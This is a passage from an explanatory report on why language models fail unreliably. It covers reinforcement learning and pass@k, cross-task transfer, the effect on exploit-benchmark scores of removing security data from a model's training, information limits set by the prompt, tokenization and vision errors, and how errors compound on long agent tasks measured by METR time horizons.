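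Other experiments have found the opposite. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps in work known as ProRL. According to Khatri and colleagues, this training produced solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that studies with artificial tasks have also found large increases in pass@k. Such tasks give researchers more control over what the model has to learn.

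Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same model. Training a Qwen model on mathematics raised its pass@1 on a set of competition problems but lowered its pass@1024. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They conclude that the effect depends on the model, the training data and the benchmark, and that large gains are most likely where the original model does badly.

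A higher pass@1024 still doesn't prove that a model has learned something new. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in 1,000, that chance rises to 64%. The original model could already produce the solution, but so rarely that most users would call the ability new.

To look directly for new methods, Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies each model used across 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the original model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the original model's answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the original model's answers checked pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained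 model's answers used binary search, which is usually faster. But 16 answers are too few to show that the original model would never use binary search on that question.

For reliability, the answer to this dispute matters less than it might seem. Suppose that Yue and colleagues are right and training adds no new abilities. Take 100 problems that a model solves in 30% of attempts. After training, it solves 90 of them 95% of the time and the other ten never. With these invented numbers:

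| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| pass@1 | 30% | 85.5% |
| pass^4 | 0.8% | 73% |
| pass@256 | about 100% | 90% |

This would be a loss for someone who needs one correct proof and can check hundreds of attempts, but a large improvement for a company that answers each customer once. Such training might fix the top models' weakness on Humanity's First Exam, because they can do every family of tasks but don't succeed every time. Many of the exam's questions, such as those that involve counting coffee mugs, also have answers that a program can check.

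Distillation can add abilities even on the sceptical account. Yue and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The distilled model scored well above the original at every number of attempts they compared. This supports von Werra's claim that good data can fill a gap, but distillation requires a teacher model that already has the skill, and developers of the best models often don't have one.

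### Does training on some tasks help with others?

The work needed to close gaps one by one depends on transfer, which is how fixing one failure affects others. An engineer can close many more gaps in a week if fixing one failure also fixes ten related ones. But if fixes cause new failures elsewhere, the developer may never close all the gaps.

Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on programming, planning, general knowledge and other tasks. Both improved at mathematics, but on many of the other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved Qwen's programming but didn't improve everything else.

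Training the models to imitate written solutions was riskier. After training on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions, Gemma got worse on every task outside mathematics. Qwen had mixed results, but it did better than the versions trained with reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model, which probably made them a better match for Qwen than for Gemma.

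The researchers explain these results by separating the choice of a strategy from the ability to carry it out. Training on mathematics makes a model favor the strategies that work in mathematics, and this preference carries over to other problems that the model treats as similar. The preference helps when those problems need the same strategies, but when they need different ones, the model may stop using a method that had worked. A developer therefore can't assume that training in one field will help in another, or even that it will do no harm.

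These models are much smaller than the leading ones and were trained on only one or two subjects. Training on a wider range of tasks may transfer better. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from Moonshot AI, found that reinforcement learning on visual tasks also improved scores on two text-only tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond.

### What happened when Moonshot removed the hacking data

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer Moonshot model, provides evidence on a much larger scale. Moonshot released it through its own apps and API in October 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by November 4, so the company tried to limit the model's usefulness for cyberattacks. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security-related data from two later stages of training but kept general programming tasks. The second of these stages was reinforcement learning.

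Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
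| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the security data | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% |

Even without the security data, the new model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3. Transfer from programming is a likely reason. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program behaves, write code of its own and fix it when it fails. Ordinary programming tasks provide practice in all of these.

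Explanations other than transfer are possible. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by training K3 much further, including with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. The model therefore kept whatever K3 had learned about security, and the new training may have made it better at using that knowledge. Some security material may also have remained in the programming data, since ordinary software projects contain reports of security flaws and their fixes. The comparison with K3 can't separate these effects from transfer.

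The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is more informative, because the main difference is whether their later training included the security data. General training without this data was enough to solve 81% of the tasks. Adding the data raised the score to 90.5%, which halved the failure rate from 19% to 9.5%. The test counted a task as solved if any of three attempts worked, so it measured capability, and the effect on the model's consistency is unknown.

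## Which errors would more data leave in place?

A customer with two open orders writes "Please cancel my order". If customers in this position are equally likely to mean either order, a model trained on a billion emails will pick the wrong one as often as a model trained on a million. The email doesn't specify which order the customer means, and emails from other customers don't supply that information.

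More data from the same inbox also fails to remove several other kinds of error, or removes them only in part:

- An heir asks for a personal reply. One heir would find a given letter warm and another would find it intrusive, so no letter is right for everyone.
- Most of the old replies state the wrong refund deadline, and the model learns to state it too.
- A customer sends a photo of a cracked cup, but the crack disappears when software converts the photo into the numbers that the model receives.
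- The model gives the right answer a probability of 95%, and the software that picks its words draws a wrong answer the other 5% of the time.

Missing information and differences in taste limit every model. Errors from incorrect training examples, degraded inputs and random sampling depend on how people build, train and run a particular model, so a developer can often fix them without adding more data.

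### A ceiling set by the prompt

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes a formula for the limit that applies to every model:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

*X* is the prompt and *Y* is the target output. The entropy *H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the output, in bits, before anyone reads the prompt. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among 1,024 equally likely options has ten, because it takes ten halvings to get from 1,024 options to one. The mutual information *I(X;Y)* is the average number of bits by which reading the prompt reduces uncertainty about the output. The reliability ceiling *R\** is therefore the share of that uncertainty that reading the prompt removes.

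Suppose the company has 1,024 open orders, and a cancellation is equally likely to be for any of them. Before anyone reads the email, the uncertainty is ten bits. The sender's address narrows the choice to that customer's two orders, which leaves one bit. The email supplies nine of the ten bits, so *R\** is 90%.

No model can exceed this ceiling because processing a message can't add information about something outside it, a standard result called the data processing inequality. The model converts the email into internal numbers and then converts those into an answer. Either step can lose information about which order the customer meant, but neither can add any, because the email is the model's only source of information about that customer. More parameters or training data don't change this. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* used a similar ratio, which also can't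 exceed one.

Majumdar splits the remaining gap into two parts:

1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

The first part, *δᵣ*, is the share of the uncertainty that more context could resolve. In the example, it is the whole 10% gap, because the company can ask the customer which order to cancel. The second part, *δᵤ*, is the share that nothing can resolve, because the right output depends on tastes or circumstances with no fixed value. Arithmetic and fully specified programming tasks have neither part. A medical diagnosis may have a gap that further tests would close, while creative writing has a permanent one.

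The boundary between the two parts isn't sharp. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as context that someone could supply, but aesthetic judgments as unresolvable. A person who wants a wedding toast can usually say what kind they like, which means much of what looks like a matter of taste is really missing context.

### What the ceiling does not explain

*R\** measures a share of information, not accuracy. In the example, *R\** is 90%, yet every model picks the wrong order half the time. Conversely, if 1% of refund requests are fraudulent and nothing in their text distinguishes them, *R\** is zero, but a model that always answers "honest" is right 99% of the time.

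Majumdar does derive a separate bound on the failure rate:

failure rate ≥ (H(Y) − log 2N) / (L log V) − R*

*N* is the largest number of target outputs that any one answer could satisfy, *L* is the length of the output in tokens, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. If the answer is one token from a vocabulary of 1,024 order numbers, the bound is (10 − 1)/10 − 0.9, or zero. The true failure rate is at least 50%, so the bound is correct but too loose to help the company. It helps only when outputs are very uncertain and few of them are acceptable.

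A model may make no errors even when the ceiling is low. Many different programs meet the same specification, so Majumdar treats all programs that pass the tests as one output, which gives fully specified code a ceiling of 1. The same reasoning could apply to a request for a poem about rain. The request determines almost none of the words, but a reader might be happy with thousands of different poems, and a model could write an acceptable one every time.

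Factual questions raise a more serious problem. Majumdar counts missing world knowledge as part of the context that a prompt lacks. But a model can store facts in its parameters, and "Where was Dante born?" has one answer. If facts are treated as fixed, the question determines the answer and the ceiling is 1. If they count as unknown context, a model that learned them in training has information from outside the prompt, which the proof rules out. In either case, the ceiling doesn't explain why a model gets a rare fact wrong, and more documents about that fact can help.

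Majumdar says that the framework explains the jagged frontier because tasks that look alike, such as writing a legal contract and writing a persuasive legal argument, can have different ceilings. The ceiling may explain part of the difference between those two tasks, but it can't explain failures at counting or arithmetic, where the input determines the answer. Comparing 9.11 with 9.9, counting mugs without steam, and making the last move in a 15-puzzle all have a ceiling of 1, so the theorem allows a model to be perfect at them.

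According to an appendix to the paper, an answer can be fully determined and still be too hard to compute. The prime factors of a 600-digit number are an example. To explain failures on easy, fully specified tasks, such as counting the mugs in a photo, we have to look at the model and its training.

### The evidence from benchmarks

Majumdar also looks for signs of these ceilings in published scores, using an existing measure of whether a benchmark is saturated:

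S = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The gap is the difference between the best and fifth-best models' scores. An index near 1 means the top five are hard to tell apart statistically. The best scores on highly saturated mathematics benchmarks were all nearly perfect. All but one of the seven writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most had best scores well below the maximum. The paper takes this as a sign that writing involves information nobody can supply.

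This is weak evidence. The index compares five models at a single point in time, so it doesn't show that scores have stopped rising. Its standard for saturation is also loose, because it divides the variance by the square root of the number of questions, while the usual standard error divides it by the number itself. On a test of 100 questions where the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 70%, the index is 0.76, which counts as high saturation.

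A writing score depends on how strict the judge is, so 80 out of 100 doesn't mean that a fifth of the stories failed. Some question-answering tests also leveled off below 100%. Ambiguous questions could cause this, as Majumdar suggests, but so could faulty answer keys like those the MIT researchers found in older benchmarks.

### Letters hidden by tokens

Until recently, many models miscounted the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation. Software splits text into tokens, chunks chosen because they are common, and the model receives a number for each chunk instead of its letters.

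Tokens hide a word's letters from the model but preserve the information needed to count them. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the count of a letter in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens. If the word splits into "str", "aw" and "berry", the r's come to 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A model could in principle learn how many of each letter every token contains and add them up, so the ceiling for the task is still 1. Learning these counts from ordinary text is slow, however, because it rarely spells words out.

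Experiments also suggest that tokenization is only part of the problem. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy in counting a letter in a word depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred and less on how the word was split into tokens. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that every model counted the items in a list more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points, when the items were random strings, even though these used about four times as many tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model tended to answer with even numbers, and when a list had 11 items it answered "12" 85% of the time.

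Small open models can do much worse at counting letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 scored close to 33% on a test of this skill, the score expected from random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly gave one fixed answer, usually "1", whatever the word.

Training models on the question of how many r's are in "strawberry" fixed little beyond that question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading models answered it correctly but still failed on slight variants, such as a misspelling with an extra r. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on that exact question. The variants were a few deliberately chosen examples, tested on models that are now a year old, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors occur today. A model that can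 run code avoids the problem by counting the letters with a program.

### Details lost from images

A vision-language model can permanently lose information from an image. Typically, an encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a connector converts these into a form that the language model can use. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compared which images were most similar to each other before and after the connector, and found that the rankings of nearest neighbors differed by 40% to 60%. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the encoder's output from the connector's output. Models tended to fail on questions about fine detail when the relevant part of the image was poorly reconstructed. A poor reconstruction shows that the detail has become hard to recover, but doesn't prove that it has gone entirely.

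Current models struggle with images that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) asks 2,876 short questions about such images. The best of eight models answered 65.6% correctly in at least one of three attempts, and the best score on counting questions was only 27.5%. Random variation between attempts can't be the main reason for these failures, because a model that could usually answer these questions would succeed at least once in three attempts. In Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, nearly every model could do nearly every task on some attempt.

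*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on what people infer from a scene at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked cars. People answered 93.1% of the 522 questions correctly, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. Of 8,573 model failures, 53% came from misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. Another 41% involved something the model had to infer from the scene, such as a hidden quantity or a person's intention, and only 5% were errors of logic.

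Some errors occur because the model receives only part of the input. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra up to 500 frames of each video instead of 10, its score rose by 17.9 percentage points. More training on 10-frame videos could not have given the model information about an event that happened between the frames.

### Why longer reasoning helps less with images

Kelly and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped far less with images than with text, and the data processing inequality may explain why. The model reasons from its internal representation of the image, so if the encoder has lost a detail, such as the steam above a mug, longer reasoning cannot recover it.

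A model may also misread a detail that did survive. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) manually checked models' reasoning and found that they often misinterpreted the scene at the start, then reasoned from that mistake without correcting it. Larger reasoning budgets helped models organize lists of visible colors but did not consistently improve their judgments of three-dimensional structure.

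An older experiment in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) shows a similar difference between tasks. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its average accuracy by only 1.1%. Most of the gain was on inductive and deductive questions, while accuracy at spotting differences and counting patterns improved little or fell.

Longer reasoning can introduce new visual errors. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) classified the errors of the open model Vision-R1 and found that 55% were perceptual and 33% logical. On tests with detailed or misleading images, a larger share of the perceptual errors arose during the reasoning.

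More reasoning effort has mixed effects on the newest models. Between medium and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's score in Guo and colleagues' test rose from 41% to 56% on questions about whether an action was feasible, but stayed at 22% on questions about whether someone or something could reach a place. Each category has only about 47 questions on average, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

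Tools that let a model crop or enlarge an image helped more, because they let it look at the evidence again. Guo and colleagues compared four combinations of model and tools on 388 of the questions. Scores rose by between 4.9 and 20.5 percentage points, and total failures fell from 944 to 759. The setups with the largest gains also used far more reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tools alone.

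Errors about depth fell only from 102 to 101. The researchers explain that enlarging a flat image can't recover depth. But people judged depth well from the same images, so the images must contain enough clues for a viewer who can interpret them. Training on the right examples may therefore reduce these errors, even though neither zooming nor longer reasoning fixes them.

It would help to know which stage is failing before adding more compute. *See, Think, Use* (2026) separates seeing what is in an image, reasoning about it, and using the image in the answer. It then gives extra compute to the weaker of the first two stages. Where extra compute could improve that stage, this worked better than allocating the same amount at random.

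### Wrong examples and random draws

Suppose 10% of the company's old replies state the wrong refund deadline, with no pattern to the mistakes. A model that learns the inbox perfectly will assign the wrong deadline a 10% probability. Training on another million such emails would make the estimate more precise but leave it at 10%. This uncertainty is part of the irreducible term in the Chinchilla formula, since even a perfect model of the inbox can't predict which replies contain the mistake.

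The customer's reply depends on how the software chooses from the model's probabilities. One reply in ten is wrong if it draws at random in proportion to them, but every reply is right if it always takes the most probable answer. If 60% of the old replies are wrong, however, this second method makes every reply wrong. The company then has to correct the examples, because adding more like them would only reinforce the mistake.

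Majority voting over several attempts has the same strength and weakness. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five attempts is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, the majority is right only about 32% of the time, less often than a single attempt.

Random variation still matters when models have tools. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models attempted each of 161 tasks about scientific images three times, and could run code and inspect the images. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 tasks (64%) correctly all three times. Artificial Analysis found that models that solved similar numbers of tasks at least once in three attempts differed in how consistently they solved them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored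 about the same.

### Supplying what the prompt lacks

For the ambiguous cancellation, the company needs one more bit of information to tell which of the two orders the customer meant. Asking the customer provides it, which raises the ceiling from 90% to 100% and the best possible accuracy from 50% to 100%. Retrieval, which means looking up relevant records and adding them to the prompt, may provide part of it. If the delivery record makes one order 90% likely to be the right one, the ceiling rises to about 95% and the best possible accuracy to 90%.

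Majumdar proves that extra context can never lower the ceiling and can raise it by at most *δᵣ*. This result applies to the best possible model. A real model may overlook or misread the delivery record, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often this happens.

Checking a model's answer can catch a wrong sum or a program that doesn't work, but it can't determine which order a customer meant. For matters of taste, Majumdar proves that no fixed checker given only the prompt and the output can match every reader's judgment.

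### When new training damages old skills

Training on one task can also create errors on others, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters serve many tasks. Fine-tuning adjusts them to reduce errors on the new examples, and if those examples all concern mathematics, nothing in the training penalizes the model for getting worse at planning or general knowledge. Gemma-3-12B got worse in this way when Cheng and colleagues trained it on worked mathematics solutions.

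Majumdar links the damage to how similar two tasks are in structure. For each task, the theory uses a table of how much knowing one output token helps predict another, given the prompt and the rest of the output. The alignment *ρ* between two tasks is 1 if their tables have the same pattern and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. The theory predicts that the loss on the old task grows with √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.8 when *ρ* is 0.6 and still about 0.44 when *ρ* is 0.9.

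The proof gives only an upper limit on the damage, and it relies on strong simplifying assumptions. Cheng and colleagues' results also show that alignment can't be the whole explanation. Alignment is a property of the tasks, so it was the same for Gemma and Qwen3-14B, yet Qwen's results were mixed. The solutions were probably closer to what Qwen would have written itself, so its parameters may have changed less.

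The company faces the same risk if it fine-tunes its email model only on insurance. It can reduce the risk by mixing old emails into the new data, so that training still penalizes mistakes on them. The old emails then help preserve what the model can already do, even if they teach it almost nothing new.

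## What is a small gain in reliability worth on a long task?

Suppose the company turns its email model into an agent that looks up orders, checks the refund policy, issues refunds and writes replies. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. Raising its per-step reliability to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, raises that chance to about 90%.

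### How errors compound

If each step fails independently with probability *e*, and one failure ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. The longest task the agent can complete with success rate *s* is therefore:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

When *e* is small, this is about 0.69/e steps for 50% success and 0.22/e for 80%.

| Error per step | Success on one step | Success on 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
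|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 90% | 0.003% | 7 | 2 |
| 1% | 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

If a company's jobs all take 100 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% helps a great deal, but going on to 99.99% adds little. That last improvement is still valuable to a company that wants to hand over longer and longer jobs, because each added nine allows jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

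In the long-tail calculation with a = 1, error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. Using 100 times as much data therefore adds one nine of reliability and lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Doubling the length takes four times the data, so each additional example adds less length than the one before, even though length can grow without limit.

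### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that scores on short tests make progress look slower than it is. To measure execution (how well a model carries out steps) separately from planning, they gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model didn't have to know anything else or decide what to do next.

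All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce that result. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains from size did not seem to shrink, though the researchers tested at most four sizes from any one family and did not fit a scaling law.

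Sinha and colleagues also found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. They replaced a model's previous answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model correctly updated the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so mistakes carried forward did not lower the measured accuracy. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and increasing model size did not prevent the drop. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of errors with another error.

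Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers, which may be why. Deleting the earlier turns also reduced the problem in models that answered directly.

This effect matters for agents that can still recover from a mistake. If one mistake ruins the task, the task has already failed by the time the effect appears.

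The researchers also measured how many numbers each model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the compounding formula, these limits correspond to roughly one error in every 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps, respectively. At those rates, all three models would usually get full marks on a test of 100 single additions.

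These models are more than a year old, and a short program can do the whole task without a mistake. The experiment is better evidence that tiny differences in accuracy matter over many steps than it is of how long a job today's agents can handle.

### Poor returns on computing power

The philosopher Toby Ord argued the opposite in January 2025. OpenAI had published a chart showing the accuracy of its o1 model rising in a straight line, but the axis for computing power was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power again. In the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much computing. Ord points out that when steady gains require exponentially more resources, computer scientists usually see it as a sign of brute force. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train each model, but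 they don't change the shape of the curve.

Ord allows that such returns can still be worth paying for, because a model's financial value may grow much faster than its technical scores. He and Sinha and colleagues therefore disagree less than it seems. They accept that returns diminish on single steps, but argue that the length of task a model can complete is closer to what customers pay for.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper from the MIT FutureTech group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) treat a model's error rate on a task as proportional to the part of its loss that training can remove. Under that assumption and the Chinchilla scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. By the compounding formula, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete at the same reliability, so each doubling of length also takes about 90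 times as much compute. A tenfold increase in length takes about three million times as much.

They mainly ask whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones. They compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one whose budget is fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap between them eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as a benchmark scored out of 100, but it can persist or widen on a measure without one, such as the number of nines or the length of a task. For measures that grow smoothly, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

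The gap between the same two models can therefore shrink when measured by accuracy per step and grow when measured by the length of task they can complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheap model's error per step falls from 1% to 0.5% while the expensive model's falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. The gap in accuracy shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.49. But the length of task that each model completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 138 for the cheap model, and from 693 to 6,931 for the expensive one.

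Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time, so at some point a cheap model will be good enough. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job and will always prefer the more expensive model. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no available measure of capability has units of equal worth, so none can show by itself whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

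### METR's time horizons

Real jobs aren't divided into countable steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. It runs agents on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve of success rate against human time. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and its *80% time horizon* is the time at which it crosses 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people.

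METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

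That is far faster than we would expect if each doubling required 90 times as much effective compute, which counts both extra hardware and better algorithms. Ord cites estimates that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, and at that rate a 90-fold increase takes about 22 months. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the growth in horizons came from something other than lower loss in pretraining. Likely sources include reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and recovery from mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, it can do tasks ten times as long without making errors any less often.

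There is some evidence that newer models recover better from mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read through failed runs. They found that an early version of GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed, while newer models were much more likely to adapt.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the tests had few very long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling time by less than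 10%.

### Do agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord used the compounding formula to derive a prediction about METR's data. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, just as the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample falls with time, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. This doesn't require tasks to divide into equal steps.

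Under this model, the 50% horizon is always ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times as long as the 80% horizon. It is about 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, so an agent with a 12-hour half-life could do only tasks of up to about ten minutes with 99% success. If horizons double every seven months, as in the data Ord used, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 11 months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it more than three and a half years after the 50% horizon.

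The measured ratios are larger than 3.1, so requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon more than a constant risk would imply. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's figures for GPT-5, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) analyzed METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data from January 2026 and found that the fitted curves of nine out of ten leading models imply a ratio of at least 4.

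Part of the excess may come from METR's choice of curve. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to one model, a ratio of 5 would fall to about 1.6, so the ratio alone isn't enough to reject the half-life model.

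Failures on easy tasks also raise the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a constant half-life but fails 10% of tasks whatever their length, because they fall in one of its weak spots. The ratio rises from 3.1 to 5.0. Such failures shorten the 50% horizon slightly and the 80% horizon much more, and they make a 95% horizon impossible.

This may partly explain why horizons seem much shorter in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because real work is also messier than METR's tasks and some requests may be impossible at any length.

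### Falling risk or a mixture of tasks

Ord, who had earlier assumed a constant rate, wrote in February 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their risk of failure declines during a task. The month before, as Zhao recounts, Fergus Hamilton had fitted curves of the form exp(−(t/s)^κ), where *t* is the length of the task and *s* sets the scale. A κ of 1 gives a constant risk, and a smaller κ gives a risk that falls during the task. For the best models, Hamilton found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9, which imply ratios from 6.6 down to 3.5.

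Zhao objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half its tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at 38 minutes and to 50% at 156 minutes, a ratio of 4.1, although the risk of failure on each task stays constant over time. Nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones, which makes the risk seem to fall with time.

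Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the risk of failure is constant throughout each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk rises during a task, the two short runs carry less total risk than the two-hour run, so they match a shorter single run. For the typical leading model in Time Horizon 1.1, Zhao's estimate implies that this single run would last about 86 minutes.

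This points to rising risk, the reverse of Ord's revised view, but the evidence is fragile. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, there was no clear evidence that risk rose or fell for any of the ten leading models. Risk could also rise because longer tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to find out.

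The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

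### Retries and checks

Detecting mistakes can let an agent complete longer tasks than better training does. Suppose an agent fails 1% of steps, and a check after each step catches every error and lets the agent retry once. If the retry also fails 1% of the time, independently of the first attempt, both attempts fail on only 1 in 10,000 steps. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time then rises from 69 steps to 6,931.

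Real checks miss some errors, and some errors recur on every attempt:

| Arrangement | Error per step | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---:|---:|
| No check | 1% | 69 |
| Perfect check, one independent retry | 0.01% | 6,931 |
| Check that catches 90% of errors, one independent retry | 0.109% | 636 |
| Perfect check, unlimited retries, but half of the errors recur every time | 0.5% | 138 |

Nearly all remaining failures soon come from errors that the check misses or that retrying can't fix. A company then gains more from improving the check, or from training the model on the recurring errors, than from more retries.

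Checking each step also takes much less work than checking only the end result. An agent with a 1% error rate per step would complete a 693-step task without a mistake about once in 1,000 attempts. With a perfect check after every step, it would need to repeat only about seven steps.

Failures tend to recur on the same tasks, just as errors on Humanity's First Exam clustered in a few families of prompts. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

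Suppose GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed third. A single attempt would then succeed on 50% of all these tasks, and six attempts with a perfect check would succeed on 66%. If each attempt at every task instead had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would succeed on 98%.
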